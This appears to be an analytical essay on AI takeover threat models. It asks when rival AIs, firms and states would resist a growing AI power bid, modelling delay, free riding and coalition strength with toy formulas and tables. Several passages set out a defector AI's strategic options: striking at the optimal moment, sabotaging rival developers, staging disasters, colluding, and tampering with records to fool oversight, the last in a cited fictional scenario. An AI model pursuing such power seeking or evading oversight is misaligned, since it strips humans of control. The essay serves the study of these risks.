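# When to Resist an AI Whose Power Is Growing: Delay, the Cost of Going First, and Early Recognition

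## What is a growing power bid, and who would resist it?

A power bid is a sustained attempt by an AI system to gain enough power that nobody can stop or correct it. Older writing on AI risk tended to picture one machine overtaking all of civilisation within days. In a slower version, different companies and states have built many capable AI systems with different goals, and none of these systems could seize control as soon as it tried. One of them, the defector, stops cooperating with the others and starts to gather the computing power, money, allies, and access to networks and institutions it would need to take control. Each gain helps it make the next, so its power grows by a percentage each month rather than by a fixed amount. Its rivals are everyone who would lose if the bid succeeded and who could help to stop it, including the other AI systems and the companies and governments behind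 them.

The usual reason for expecting such a system is that power is useful for almost any goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines power seeking as a tendency to keep options open and acquire resources, whatever the system is trying to achieve. It gives a small example from a hide-and-seek experiment in which researchers rewarded AI agents only for hiding or for finding each other. The hiders learned to lock movable blocks into barriers, and the seekers learned to use ramps to get over them. The wider claim remains in dispute, and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that we cannot simply assume that a superintelligent system would have a primitive understanding of morality or of its instructions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the risk more seriously, but quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, which found it hard to be extremely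 confident either that the existential risk from misaligned power seeking is large or that there is none. The defector is therefore a supposition, and the question here is how the others would respond if one appeared.

### The hopeful argument

A lone defector threatens nearly everyone. If it wins full control, every other AI system loses the means to pursue its own goals, so the others have reason to stop it whether or not they care about humans. The defector can work this out too, and if it expects to face all of them together and lose, it does better not to start. On this reasoning, deterrence requires only that there are many systems with different goals and that none is stronger than the rest combined, so it doesn't depend on giving any particular system good values.

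The relevant measure is relative power, which is the defector's power divided by that of one rival. A comment under *The bullseye framework my case against AI doom* argues that a rogue agent's chance of gaining control depends mostly on its capabilities compared with those of other agents, not on their absolute level. If one of ten equal systems doubles its power, it is twice as strong as any rival but still much weaker than the other nine together.

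In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to disempower all humans if one tries. He distinguishes a single AI having this ability alone from several AIs having it only if they coordinate. He thinks people should try to keep the world strong enough that no single AI ever has it, and he expects other AIs to do much of that work. Defending against a superintelligent hacker might require a superintelligent security system, and supervising an assistant whose behaviour humans cannot follow might require another AI.

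Two other philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, give a reason to prefer many AI systems to one, even when most have bad goals. Suppose each new AI has a ten per cent chance of sharing human values. If one system controls everything, there is a ten per cent chance that it shares those values. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will share those values, and humans may also gain influence by joining a coalition, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that a single system could be better if the alternative is endless fighting among many, because humans might die as bystanders.

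In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes a version of the argument that relies less on force. The other forty-nine American states could seize Alaska's wealth, roughly a trillion dollars, by amending the constitution or winning a civil war. He argues that they don't mainly because a seizure on that scale would destroy trust in property everywhere and wreck the economy. Likewise, if a group of AIs robbed humans, each member would wonder whether it was next. Even a system that wanted only paperclips might therefore prefer to earn money and buy them, so long as there are many AIs and none can revolt alone. The AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) makes the same point about capital markets, which a seizure of human property might damage for the AIs too. The argument explains fairly well why a group might hold back, but less well who would stop a defector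 that has already begun its bid for power and expects soon not to need markets.

### What resistance can consist of

Reporting to humans is the mildest form of resistance. A rival that notices something suspicious can tell the company that runs the defector, or a government, and leave the investigation or shutdown to them. This helps only if the recipients want to act on the report. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) points out that some human groups may lean towards switching a system off, while others may want to keep it running for economic or strategic advantage.

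A rival can also refuse to trade with the defector or help it. A growing system gets much of its power through others who sell it computing time, share research or carry out tasks, so their refusal slows it down. But the refusing party loses the business, and achieves little if another supplier takes it. It is also unclear what would provoke a refusal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, argue that AIs would not shun another AI for stealing from humans, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking his own hen's eggs. If they are right, a boycott would begin only when the other AIs saw a threat to themselves.

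As a stronger response, the owner of a network or data centre can cut the defector's access by revoking its credentials, closing its accounts, or taking back the machines it runs on. Open conflict, from sabotage to war, goes further still, but there is no sharp line between cutting access and open conflict. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, imagines AI systems that use cyberattacks to sanction non-compliant ones. He also imagines AIs pooling revenue to pay for police forces that protect ordinary systems from rogue humans and rogue AIs. Such forces might in time grow strong enough to hold off small states, so a standing defence against power bids could itself become a centre of power that needs watching.

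The milder measures work best while the defector still depends on suppliers, hosts and human permission. Once it has its own machines and allies, a boycott does little, and rivals are left with harsher measures, which take more of their own resources.

### The timing objection

The hopeful argument shows that the others have a reason to stop the defector. They will do so only if there is a moment when resistance can still succeed, somebody recognises that it is necessary, and it is worth the sacrifice for whoever would have to resist. Early in the bid, resistance requires little sacrifice and would probably work, but the defector looks like any other successful system. Later, the danger is plain and a rival would willingly accept the losses needed to remove it, but by then the defector may be too strong. If these periods never overlap, a bid can succeed even when every rival is rational and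 opposes it, and a defector that foresees this has no reason to fear resistance.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer a simple model of whether resistance is possible in time. It has a front-runner that prepares an attack and a later system that prepares a defence. Let AT be the time the attack takes to prepare, DT the time the defence takes, and LT the lag, meaning how far the later system's development trails the front-runner's. The front-runner ends up alone if

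AT < LT + DT.

The time each system needs to become capable of attack or defence is the same for both in the model, so it doesn't affect the outcome. With a lag of 15 units, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the defence is ready at 18, before the attack, and the later system survives. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and the same defence time, the attack comes long before the defence is ready. When the two philosophers allow for modest uncertainty around these values, the probability that one system ends up alone is about 0.3 per cent in the short-lag case and close to 100 per cent in the long-lag case.

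The formula favours attack, since a defender has to make up its lag as well as build its defence. But it also helps the defender by assuming that it starts work as soon as it can, without first needing proof that an attack is coming or considering whether someone else might do the work instead. Real rivals would face both difficulties. Even the sceptical *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* accepts that bad goals may be hard to detect, because advanced systems are difficult to interpret and one that planned to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce it.

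### Who pays?

In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone and from which those who did not contribute cannot be excluded. A sea wall is a standard example. Stopping a defector has the same structure. If one rival does it, all the others are safe too, including those that did nothing and kept trading with the defector to the end. Each wants the defector stopped but would prefer that someone else do it. Leaving others to provide a benefit one shares is called free riding. It is an example of the broader pattern that AI Safety Book's *Collective action problems* describes, in which AI developers, nations and other actors each follow their own interest and reach a result that is bad for all of them.

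Suppose ten rivals would each lose 100 if the bid succeeded. Any one of them could resist and lower the defector's chance of success by ten percentage points, but would lose 15 by doing so. That rival would gain only 10 in expectation, so it stays out, even though the ten together would gain 100. In general, let c be a rival's loss from resisting, L each rival's loss if the bid succeeds, n the number of rivals and r the reduction in the defector's chance of success. Resistance is individually rational, meaning worthwhile for one rival given its own gains and losses, only if rL > c. It is worthwhile for the group if nrL > c. In this example, resistance that lowers the chance by between 1.5 and 15 percentage points is worthwhile for the group, yet no rival will do it alone.

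This counts against the hopeful argument. More rivals means more systems that could resist, but none of them has a stronger reason to. With a hundred rivals instead of ten, the lower limit falls to 0.15 points and the upper one stays at 15, so the range in which everybody waits gets wider. A rival with far more to lose than the others, perhaps because it is the obvious next victim, may still find it worthwhile to resist alone. Rivals that can bind each other to share the burden of resisting would also escape the problem.

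### Preventive and pre-emptive action

A rival that acts early has to justify it as either pre-emptive or preventive. Pre-emptive action means striking just before an attack that seems imminent, so it requires evidence of what the opponent is about to do. Preventive action means striking when no attack is imminent because the opponent will be stronger later, so it requires only a forecast of the opponent's power and a fear of how it will use it. Resistance to a growing power bid will mostly have to be preventive, because a system that expands through contracts and purchases may show no sign of attacking until the attack would succeed, and a rival that waits for such a sign may act too late.

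Goldstein explains the preventive motive with the bargaining model of war, which political scientists use to ask why states fight when fighting destroys things both sides want. A peaceful division would normally leave both better off, but it can fail when power is shifting, because the rising side cannot credibly promise to keep to the terms later. Suppose that in a year a defector and a rival must divide resources worth 100. Each would lose 10 by fighting, and the odds are even today but will be four to one in the defector's favor by then. Fighting now is worth 40 to the rival (half of 100, minus the 10 lost). Fighting in a year would be worth only 10, so the defector would have little reason to offer more. A promise of 45 would keep the peace if anybody could enforce it. Goldstein has conflict between AIs and humanity in mind, but the reasoning doesn't depend on which side is human.

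States face the same pressure. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that destabilising AI developments could upset the balance of power and make war between great powers more likely. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* says that an actor who sees a rival about to become capable of world takeover has an interest in destroying that rival first, and it treats this as a danger to avoid. The incentive would exist even if the feared AI were impossible to build, as long as people believed it was possible. So the hopeful argument relies on a readiness to strike early that could also start wars against systems that were never going to attack anyone.

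### What the argument takes for granted

The hopeful argument assumes that the systems' goals differ. A thousand copies of one model may amount to a single party, and Yudkowsky and Soares count instances that work towards the same end as pieces of the same AI. Even AIs with different goals may not resist. Carlsmith describes how other AIs, seeing a rebellion begin, might join the first mover without any prior agreement, hoping for a share of the spoils. A rival that expects the bid to succeed can join it rather than resist or stand aside, and the AI making the bid can make joining attractive if it has something to offer.

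The argument also assumes that the systems are not colluding. Eric Drexler, in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, argues that designers can readily prevent collusion by using many diverse systems with opposed roles and restricted communication. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could well cooperate where humans cannot, by inspecting each other's minds or jointly building a successor they all trust. Drexler's case is strongest for systems that people deliberately arrange this way, and independently owned agents may not be. The joint attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 also gives some reason for caution.

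Finally, growth has to be gradual enough for rivals to exist. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, at only 5 to 10 per cent. This depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If the figure is above one, progress is self-reinforcing. He thinks it may be about as likely as not that the figure has recently been above one, though he calls the estimates extremely noisy, and he expects it to be lower when chips and outside data stop growing. Yudkowsky and Soares find it plausible that a single AI will use a breakthrough to dominate all competitors, but consider this a hard call. If they are right, rivals may never get a chance to resist. Gradual growth would give time to both the rivals and the defector.

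## Does delay always favour the defector?

Delay favours whichever side grows faster, and an invented example shows how much depends on this. Ten rivals have power 1 each. The defector starts with half the power of one rival, and its relative power doubles every four months, so after t months

d(t) = 0.5 × 2^(t/4).

If k rivals fight it together, they win with probability

k / (k + d).

If all ten rivals act together at month 0, they have twenty times the defector's power and a 95 per cent chance of winning. By month 8 the defector is twice as strong as any one rival, and their chance has fallen to 83 per cent. It is 71 per cent at month 12 and 56 per cent at month 16. It drops below 80 per cent at month 9.3, when the defector becomes more than 2.5 times as strong as any one rival, so rivals who want at least an 80 per cent chance of winning have a little over nine months to act.

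The early months of delay do little harm. Waiting from month 0 to month 1 lowers the rivals' chance by less than one percentage point, while waiting from month 12 to month 13 lowers it by almost four. The defector grows by about 19 per cent in both months, but it is still small in the first, so that growth hardly changes the balance of power.

The window closes only if the defector grows faster than its rivals. If d doubles every two months, the window closes in half the time, at month 4.6. If the rivals grow as fast as the defector, d stays at 0.5 and the window never closes, however powerful the defector gets in absolute terms. If the defector doubles its power every four months and the rivals double theirs every eight, d doubles every eight months and the 80 per cent window lasts 18.6 months. If the rivals instead doubled their power every three months, the defector would fall steadily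 further behind.

In general, if T is the time d takes to double, the chance of k rivals falls to p at

t = T × log₂[k(1 − p) / (p × d(0))].

The window is proportional to T but grows only with the logarithm of the number of rivals. Going from ten rivals to twenty therefore adds only one doubling time, or four months, while halving the defector's relative growth rate adds more than nine. So having many rivals may offer less protection than it seems, even if none of them tries to free ride.

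### Testing the win formula

The formula k/(k + d) is a simple case of one that economists use for contests of many kinds, from wars to lawsuits. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses a more general version that raises each side's power to an exponent m:

k^m / (k^m + d^m).

The example sets the exponent m to 1. *Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) explains that a low exponent describes a noisy conflict in which luck counts for a lot. When m is near zero the outcome is a lottery, and as m grows without limit the stronger side always wins. The table applies several versions of the formula to the same ten rivals and the same defector.

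| Assumption | Month 0 | Month 8 | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 20 | Falls below 80% at month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example (m = 1) | 95% | 83% | 71% | 56% | 38% | 9.3 |
| More luck (m = 0.5) | 82% | 69% | 61% | 53% | 44% | 1.3 |
| Less luck (m = 3) | over 99% | 99% | 94% | 66% | 20% | 14.6 |
| Stronger side always wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 17.3 |
| Rivals' power counts double | 98% | 91% | 83% | 71% | 56% | 13.3 |
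| Defector's power counts double | 91% | 71% | 56% | 38% | 24% | 5.3 |
| Gap in power decides, not ratio | 95% | 93% | 87% | 65% | 13% | 13.9 |

The less luck affects the outcome, the longer the rivals can safely wait, and the more suddenly their chances then fall. If the stronger side always wins, delay does no harm for seventeen months, but soon afterwards the rivals are certain to lose. They would therefore need to know the defector's power very accurately, since a small mistake near month 17 would turn certain victory into defeat. When luck matters more, their chances start lower, but at month 20 they would still win more than four times in ten.

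The last row of the table uses a different formula. The economist Ewerhart writes that, on accounts of military practice, extra troops should bring increasing returns for as long as the enemy has more of them, and declining returns after that. The ratio formula doesn't behave this way. Hirshleifer proposed an alternative that does, in which the winning chance depends on the gap between the two sides:

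1 / (1 + e^(h(d − k))).

Here h sets how much the gap matters, and the table uses a value that gives the rivals the same 95 per cent chance at the start. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited conflicts on a uniform battlefield with full information, and the gap formula suited those with refuges, poor information and tired victors. A defector with copies of itself on machines in many countries would have refuges, so the gap formula may fit that case better. When everyone grows at the same rate, the ratio between the two sides stays the same but the gap widens, so under the gap formula the ten rivals' chance improves as long as they started out ahead.

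Under the gap formula, it can also make sense for a side to give up. In Hirshleifer's example, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first commits about 66 units of effort, and the second commits none and settles for a share of about 7 per cent. Once an opponent has committed enough, a side does better by submitting than by trying to keep up. Delay could therefore lead rivals to give up without a fight, which is worse for them than fighting at poorer odds if the defector intends to leave them nothing.

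The advantage of defence also matters. Jia and Skaperdas represent it by giving one side's power more weight. In the original example, a weight of two moves the 80 per cent date four months earlier or later, depending on which side has the advantage. It is not obvious which side that would be, because rivals are defending when they guard their own networks but attacking when they have to drive the defector out of its data centres. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that in cybersecurity the balance can depend on how much both sides spend. If an attacker and a defender can each find only one weakness in the defender's systems, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. A defender with the resources to find and fix nearly all the weaknesses is much harder to beat. Rivals may therefore gain from a delay if they use it to improve their security.

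Growth may also come in jumps. Suppose the defector stays at 0.5 for a year and then a breakthrough multiplies its power by eight. It ends up where smooth growth would have taken it by month 12, but the rivals' chance drops from 95 to 71 per cent at once, and they would have had no warning in the previous eleven months. Any jump of more than fivefold from the starting level would end the 80 per cent window in one step. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a jump that outsiders could easily miss. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the institute had already tested, completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. It did so in three of ten attempts, and there had been no new model release.

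Even without a breakthrough, chance can produce a leader. *“Redundant” AI alignment* models a population of AIs in which the others can shut down any one that gets out of control, provided their combined capability is greater. If improvements arrive at random and each one multiplies an AI's capability, the gap between the strongest system and the typical one keeps growing. While the spread is still narrow, ten AIs keep the probability of an uncontrolled escape to 15 per cent or less, with 95 per cent confidence. After a long period of improvement, the probability is still quite likely to exceed 10 per cent even with two hundred AIs. The inputs are guesses, including an average chance of 5 per cent that any given AI turns against humans, but the increase in risk over time follows from the way improvements compound.

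The example also assumes that ten rivals with power 1 each form a coalition with power 10. PoliSciData's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* summarises work by political scientists Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay, who argue that real coalitions fall short of such a sum because partners free ride and compete with each other. *“Redundant” AI alignment* includes a penalty for this that grows with the number of cooperating systems. If the penalty halves the ten rivals' effective power, the 80 per cent window shrinks from 9.3 months to 5.3. If it cancels the whole benefit of cooperating, the rivals are no better than one system and have only a 67 per cent chance on the first day.

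It is uncertain how well any such formula describes real conflict. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the standard ratio of military capabilities was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes between states end. A measure they built from the same data with machine learning did about ten times better. Power evidently matters, but a simple ratio of resources is a poor measure of it.

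Jia and Skaperdas found only a few studies that estimate these formulas from real battles. In one they describe, of battles since 1600, better leadership raised an attacker's chance of winning by about 45 percentage points and surprise raised it by about 14. An extra unit of numerical superiority, such as three to one instead of two to one, added only about 5. The historians who rated leadership and surprise already knew who had won, which may have inflated the ratings. Still, if surprise matters as much among AI systems, a defector that chooses its moment could do considerably better than d suggests, and so could rivals that strike before it is ready.

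### When waiting hurts the defector

The example keeps the number of rivals at ten. In practice companies will go on building new systems while the defector prepares, and an informal model of slow AI takeover suggests that this could make waiting dangerous for the defector. An AI would succeed against humanity with probability P, which starts at 1 per cent and rises as it gathers knowledge and resources. After that it would have to defeat the other AIs. If there are N contenders with equal odds, its overall chance is

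P / N.

Waiting raises P, but it also raises N. Everything turns on which rises faster.

Suppose first that P doubles every year and N, which starts at one, grows by half. The AI's overall chance then rises by a third each year and reaches nearly 7 per cent after six and a half years, when P hits 100 per cent. Waiting longer would lower that chance, because P can't rise further and new contenders keep arriving. So the AI builds up its strength quietly until that point and then strikes. It would also prefer a quick plan to a thorough one. A plan that is ready in three years, but never has more than a 50 per cent chance against humanity, would give the AI an overall chance of about 15 per cent.

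Suppose instead that the growth rates are swapped, so that P grows by half each year and N doubles. The overall chance of success is then 1 per cent today, 0.75 per cent in a year and 0.56 per cent in two, so the best time to attack is now. This would also be true if the chance started at 0.1 per cent, since only the growth rates matter. The AIs with the worst prospects would be the most willing to gamble, and the world might see a run of failed attempts long before a serious one. That would help the resisters, who would learn what an attempt looks like from systems too weak to succeed.

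A slow-growing AI could also hold back its competitors. It might sabotage other developers, or stage a disaster that turns people against new AI. Suppose this halves its own odds once but cuts the growth of N from 100 to 20 per cent a year. If it does this after three years, its overall chance eventually rises to about 2 per cent, twice that of an immediate attack. After six years, there are already too many contenders for this to work.

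In a third case, defeating humanity also puts the winner far ahead of all other AIs. The division by N no longer applies, and waiting looks attractive again. But the other AIs can see this too, so once one of them gets close to success, stopping it becomes their most urgent aim, and they help humans bring it down. They then do the same to the next AI that takes the lead. This is the strongest form of the hopeful argument, but the model simply assumes that the others join in and don't free ride.

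The model also relies on the strong assumption that each AI is a single-minded maximiser that needs the whole world for its own purpose, so a system that wants paperclips and one that wants pencils are enemies. If they could divide the world instead, new arrivals would be less threatening, and an AI that could expect to get 5 per cent of what it wants by living peacefully with the others would be foolish to risk that for a 1 per cent chance of everything. But the AIs would have to trust each other to keep the bargain, which is harder when power is shifting.

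Equal odds are also doubtful. Newcomers may pose little threat to an early AI with a head start, so N would overstate the competition. Latecomers with better designs and more computing power would be more dangerous than equal odds imply. And if building an advanced AI takes an enormous facility, few newcomers will appear, and the fast-growth case applies again.

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario in which a defector faces this time pressure but is willing to accept less than full control of the world. Agent-4, an AI that has escaped its American developer, and its Chinese ally, Deep-2, estimate that they have a 10 per cent chance of takeover. They could gather more resources by waiting, but the United States has far more computing power and is using it to improve a rival AI, Elara-3, which will soon overtake them. They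 use their weapons as a threat and settle for a share of outer space instead. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the last quarter for the United States and its allies. Delay hurts the two AIs only because their rival is growing faster. According to a comment in the scenario, they would have succeeded in taking over if they had had more time before Elara-3 overtook them.

### What resisters can gain from waiting

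Rivals that wait may learn whether they are really facing a power bid, and the value of waiting depends on how soon they learn it. Suppose the ten rivals of the example see a suspicious system and think it equally likely to be a defector or harmless. They would lose 100 in total if a bid succeeded, and 20 if they attacked a harmless system. Leaving aside the losses in a real fight, their expected loss is about 12 if they attack at month 0, mostly because the system may be harmless. It is less than 5 if they wait until month 4 and know the truth by then, but 22 if they don't learn the truth until month 16. In this example, waiting for a definite answer is better than attacking at month 0 if the answer arrives within about eleven months.

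The calculation overstates the value of waiting, because it assumes that the evidence will settle the matter. In the AI Futures scenario, the American government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for hidden goals. Elara-3 grows more confident that Agent-4 is working against humans, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, and human experts find the results ambiguous. If the defector can corrupt the investigation, a month of investigating may produce very little information, while the defector keeps growing at its usual rate.

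Rivals can also use the time to recruit allies. In the original example, five rivals that act at month 0 would win with probability 91 per cent, and ten that act at month 4 would have the same chance. Doubling the coalition in four months only makes up for the defector's growth over those months. Waiting to recruit therefore improves the odds if the coalition grows faster than the defector, and recruitment gets harder once most of the possible members have joined. The United States in the scenario recruits quickly by offering other countries a share of 15 per cent of its AI computing power and giving its closest allies seats on an oversight committee. But more than a dozen countries turn it down and start using Agent-4, so the defector gains allies over the same weeks.

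Finally, rivals can use the time to grow stronger. They can buy computing power, train better models and repair weaknesses in their networks, all of which slow the growth of d without attacking anyone. This may be the most attractive use of delay, since the investment keeps some of its value even if the suspected system proves harmless. In the scenario, more than 300,000 automated researchers work on Elara-3, which narrowly regains the lead within weeks. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project finds this course of events a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic. But over the same period Agent-4 gains control over weapons in several countries, and without that control it would have nothing to bargain with.

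### No measurement of a defector's growth

Nobody has measured how fast a defector's power grows, which makes all of this harder to apply. The four-month doubling in the example happens to resemble a well-known figure for AI progress. In May 2026 AISI calculated, using results from the research non-profit METR, that the length of software tasks AI models can complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months if Claude Mythos Preview is included. AISI's own estimate of the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than expected from either cyber trend, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

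These figures give the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. A model that moves from four-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks is not necessarily twice as hard to shut down. It might be far more than twice as dangerous if the longer tasks include one that lets it escape its developer's control, or hardly more dangerous if it still lacks machines, money and allies. AISI also ran its longer simulated attacks on small networks that nobody was defending and where the model already had a foothold. AISI says the evidence doesn't show how these abilities would carry over to defended systems in the real world.

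Even a perfect measure of capability would not show how one system compares with the rest, and the example depends on that comparison. The trend line follows the most capable models at any given time, whoever built them, so it rises just as fast when all developers advance together as when one system pulls ahead. If all developers advanced together, d would not change.

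## Can the chance to stop it pass before any single rival has reason to act?

It can, and in the ten-rival example it does. A rival that acts alone pays the whole cost itself, so acting is individually rational only if

(probability that this is a bid) × (rise in the chance of stopping it if this rival acts) × L ≥ c.

This is the earlier condition rL > c with one more factor, because a real rival can't be sure that it faces a bid. The first factor rises as evidence builds up, while the second falls as the defector grows.

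Suppose the system really is a defector. Its rivals put the probability of a bid at 5 per cent in month 0, and their estimate doubles every four months until it reaches 100 per cent. The defector grows as before, and a lone rival beats it with probability 1/(1 + d). If nobody resists, the bid succeeds and each rival loses 100.

| Month | Probability of a bid | Lone rival's chance of winning | Expected gain to that rival | Expected gain to all ten if it acts | Chance of winning if all ten fight |
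|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 67% | 3.3 | 33 | 95% |
| 4 | 10% | 50% | 5.0 | 50 | 91% |
| 8 | 20% | 33% | 6.7 | 67 | 83% |
| 12 | 40% | 20% | 8.0 | 80 | 71% |
| 16 | 80% | 11% | 8.9 | 89 | 56% |
| 17.3 | 100% | 9% | 9.1 | 91 | 50% |
| 20 | 100% | 6% | 5.9 | 59 | 38% |
| 24 | 100% | 3% | 3.0 | 30 | 24% |

If resisting costs 8, a lone rival has reason to act only between months 12 and 18. The full coalition's chance of winning falls below 80 per cent at month 9.3, so the lone rival's window opens almost three months after the coalition's has closed. When the lone rival does act, its chance of winning is only 20 per cent, down from 67 per cent at the start.

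If a rival loses 20 by resisting, none ever acts alone, because its expected gain never exceeds 9.1. But until about month 26, the ten rivals together would gain more than 20 if any one of them resisted, so the group would be better off if one did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes cases where a few people produce the good and the rest ride free from cases where nobody produces it, so there is a free-rider problem but no free riding. At a cost of 20, no rival fights. At a cost of 8, one rival fights and a second stays out, because joining would gain it at most 7.6. The one rival fights at poor odds while the other nine watch, and every rival would prefer to be one of those watching.

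Free riding causes only part of the delay. If all ten rivals could act as one, each bearing a cost of 8, joint action would become worthwhile at month 3.2, when they would still have a 92 per cent chance of winning. Weak evidence therefore explains the first three months of waiting, and the other nine come from having to act alone. At a cost of 20 each, even a united group would wait until month 9.3, just as the 80 per cent window closes.

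A rival may also wait after the condition holds, because later evidence may clear the system and spare the rival the loss of 8. Allowing for this, the best time for a lone rival to strike is about month 16, when the defector is more than eight times as strong as the rival.

### What would bring a lone rival in earlier

As long as suspicion grows at least as fast as the defector, the lone rival's expected gain keeps rising until it is certain, and then falls. The most it can ever gain is therefore

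L / (1 + D),

where D is the defector's relative power at the moment of certainty. In the example D is 10, so a rival will act alone at some point only if resisting costs less than an eleventh of what it stands to lose. If suspicion grows more slowly than the defector, the prospects are worse. When the estimate doubles every eight months instead of every four, the gain peaks at 3.5 in month 4, with the probability of a bid still at 7 per cent.

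One much stronger rival would change the result. A rival with four times the power of the others, facing the same cost of 8, would act at month 4, when it still had an 80 per cent chance of winning by itself. At a cost of 20, it would act at month 12, when that chance had fallen to 50 per cent. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the general case, in which a subgroup (here just the strong rival), perhaps much smaller than the whole, may benefit even if only its own members contribute. But a strong rival may also have more to lose in the fight, and if its cost grows with its size, much of the advantage disappears.

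A larger L has the same effect, since only the ratio of cost to loss matters. If each rival stood to lose 400 instead of 100, a cost of 20 would no longer deter everyone, and a lone rival would act at month 4. A loss that large may be realistic if the defector would leave its rivals nothing.

Earlier evidence helps because it makes the rival surer of the threat while the defector is still weak. Suppose the estimate starts at 20 per cent, which is equivalent to all the evidence arriving eight months earlier. The peak gain rises from 9.1 to 29, and a rival facing a cost of 20, which never acted under the original estimate, now has reason to act between months 4 and 12. More than half of that period falls inside the coalition's 80 per cent window.

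When luck matters less, waiting is safer for the group, but a rival is also less likely to act alone. With the exponent in the win formula set to 3, which leaves little to luck, a lone rival's expected gain peaks at 5.3 before month 3 and then falls sharply, so it never acts, even at a cost of 8. With the exponent at 0.5, weak fighters have a real chance of winning, and a rival facing a cost of 20 would act between about months 16 and 20.

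### Landowners and a spreading invader

Economists who study invasive species have examined a similar gap between what benefits a group and what benefits each member. In *Cooperation, Spatial-Dynamic Externalities, and Invasive Species Management*, Epanchin-Niell and Wilen (2010) simulate a grid of 225 land parcels, each with its own owner. An invasive species, such as a weed, starts on the central parcel and spreads to adjoining ones at each step unless somebody stops it. An owner whose land is about to be invaded can pay to guard each border with an invaded neighbour, or let the invader in and suffer the damage. An owner acting alone guards the borders only if this costs no more than one period's damage to that parcel.

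If guarding a single border costs slightly more than that, the four nearest owners all give up, so does everyone after them, and the invader fills the landscape. The owner of the central parcel could clear it at the start, but this pays only if clearing costs less than the long-run damage to that parcel, which is about 21 times the damage in one period at the simulation's 5 per cent discount rate. Neither calculation includes the other 220 parcels. In *Individual and Cooperative Management of Invasive Species in Human-mediated Landscapes* (2015), the same two economists note that damage grows roughly with the square of the distance the invader has spread, so controlling it early, often as soon as somebody discovers the invasion, usually benefits the landscape as a whole.

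Epanchin-Niell and Wilen then let some of the owners pool their money. When the owner of the invaded parcel and the four neighbours do so, they stop the invader over a wider range of costs than they could separately. Adding the eight owners two steps away widens the range markedly, though it remains far smaller than the range over which a central planner would act. Even so, cooperation among a few owners is often enough to stop the invasions that would otherwise do the most damage. If this carries over to a defector and its rivals, the rivals might not all need to join, as long as the nearest ones do.

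Unlike a defector, a weed can't hide, bargain or choose when to act, and the owners in the simulation know exactly where it is. But the basic condition for action applies beyond weeds. In *Multilateral governance of invasive alien species management* (2026), a region starts eradication only when the size of the invading population, multiplied by the value of removing a little of it, exceeds the cost of starting. A larger population triggers more eradication. This makes sense when effort is more productive against a larger invasion, but effort against a defector becomes less productive over time.

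### Fighting divided or united

So far each rival has fought alone or as part of a full coalition. In *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, the physicists Park and Tegmark (2023) study the cases in between, though with people rather than AI rivals. A "pro-human movement" that wants AI to assist workers, not replace them, opposes the companies and supporters pushing for replacement. Artists and writers are already losing work, while lawyers and others may lose theirs later, and Park and Tegmark ask why the later victims don't help the earlier ones.

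Their model splits the resisters into m parts and their opponents into n parts. The two sides fight a chain of battles along a line of territories, as Napoleon's France and its enemies fought across Europe. Each victory moves the front one step towards the loser's end. The resisters win if they push the front n steps forward, and lose if the opponents push it m steps back. Mathematicians call this the gambler's ruin problem, after a gambler who bets until he wins a fixed sum or loses all his money.

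Splitting a side also weakens it in each battle, because only one part fights at a time. Let s be the opponents' total strength divided by the resisters' total strength. Each part of the resistance is then weaker than the part it faces by a factor of

ρ = sm/n,

and it wins a battle with probability 1/(1 + ρ). The resisters' chance of winning the whole conflict is

q(m) = (1 − ρ^m) / (1 − ρ^(m+n)),

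or m/(m + n) if ρ is exactly 1.

With a single defector, n = 1. The ten rivals in the example together have ten times the power of one, so s = d/10. If the rivals are fully united, m is also 1, and the formula gives 10/(10 + d), the same chance as before. The other columns of the next table show the chance if the rivals form two equal blocs or if each fights alone.

| Month | United (m = 1) | Two blocs (m = 2) | Ten separate rivals (m = 10) |
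|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| 4 | 91% | 97% | 91% |
| 8 | 83% | 90% | 50% |
| 12 | 71% | 74% | 25% |
| 16 | 56% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 20 | 38% | 29% | 6% |

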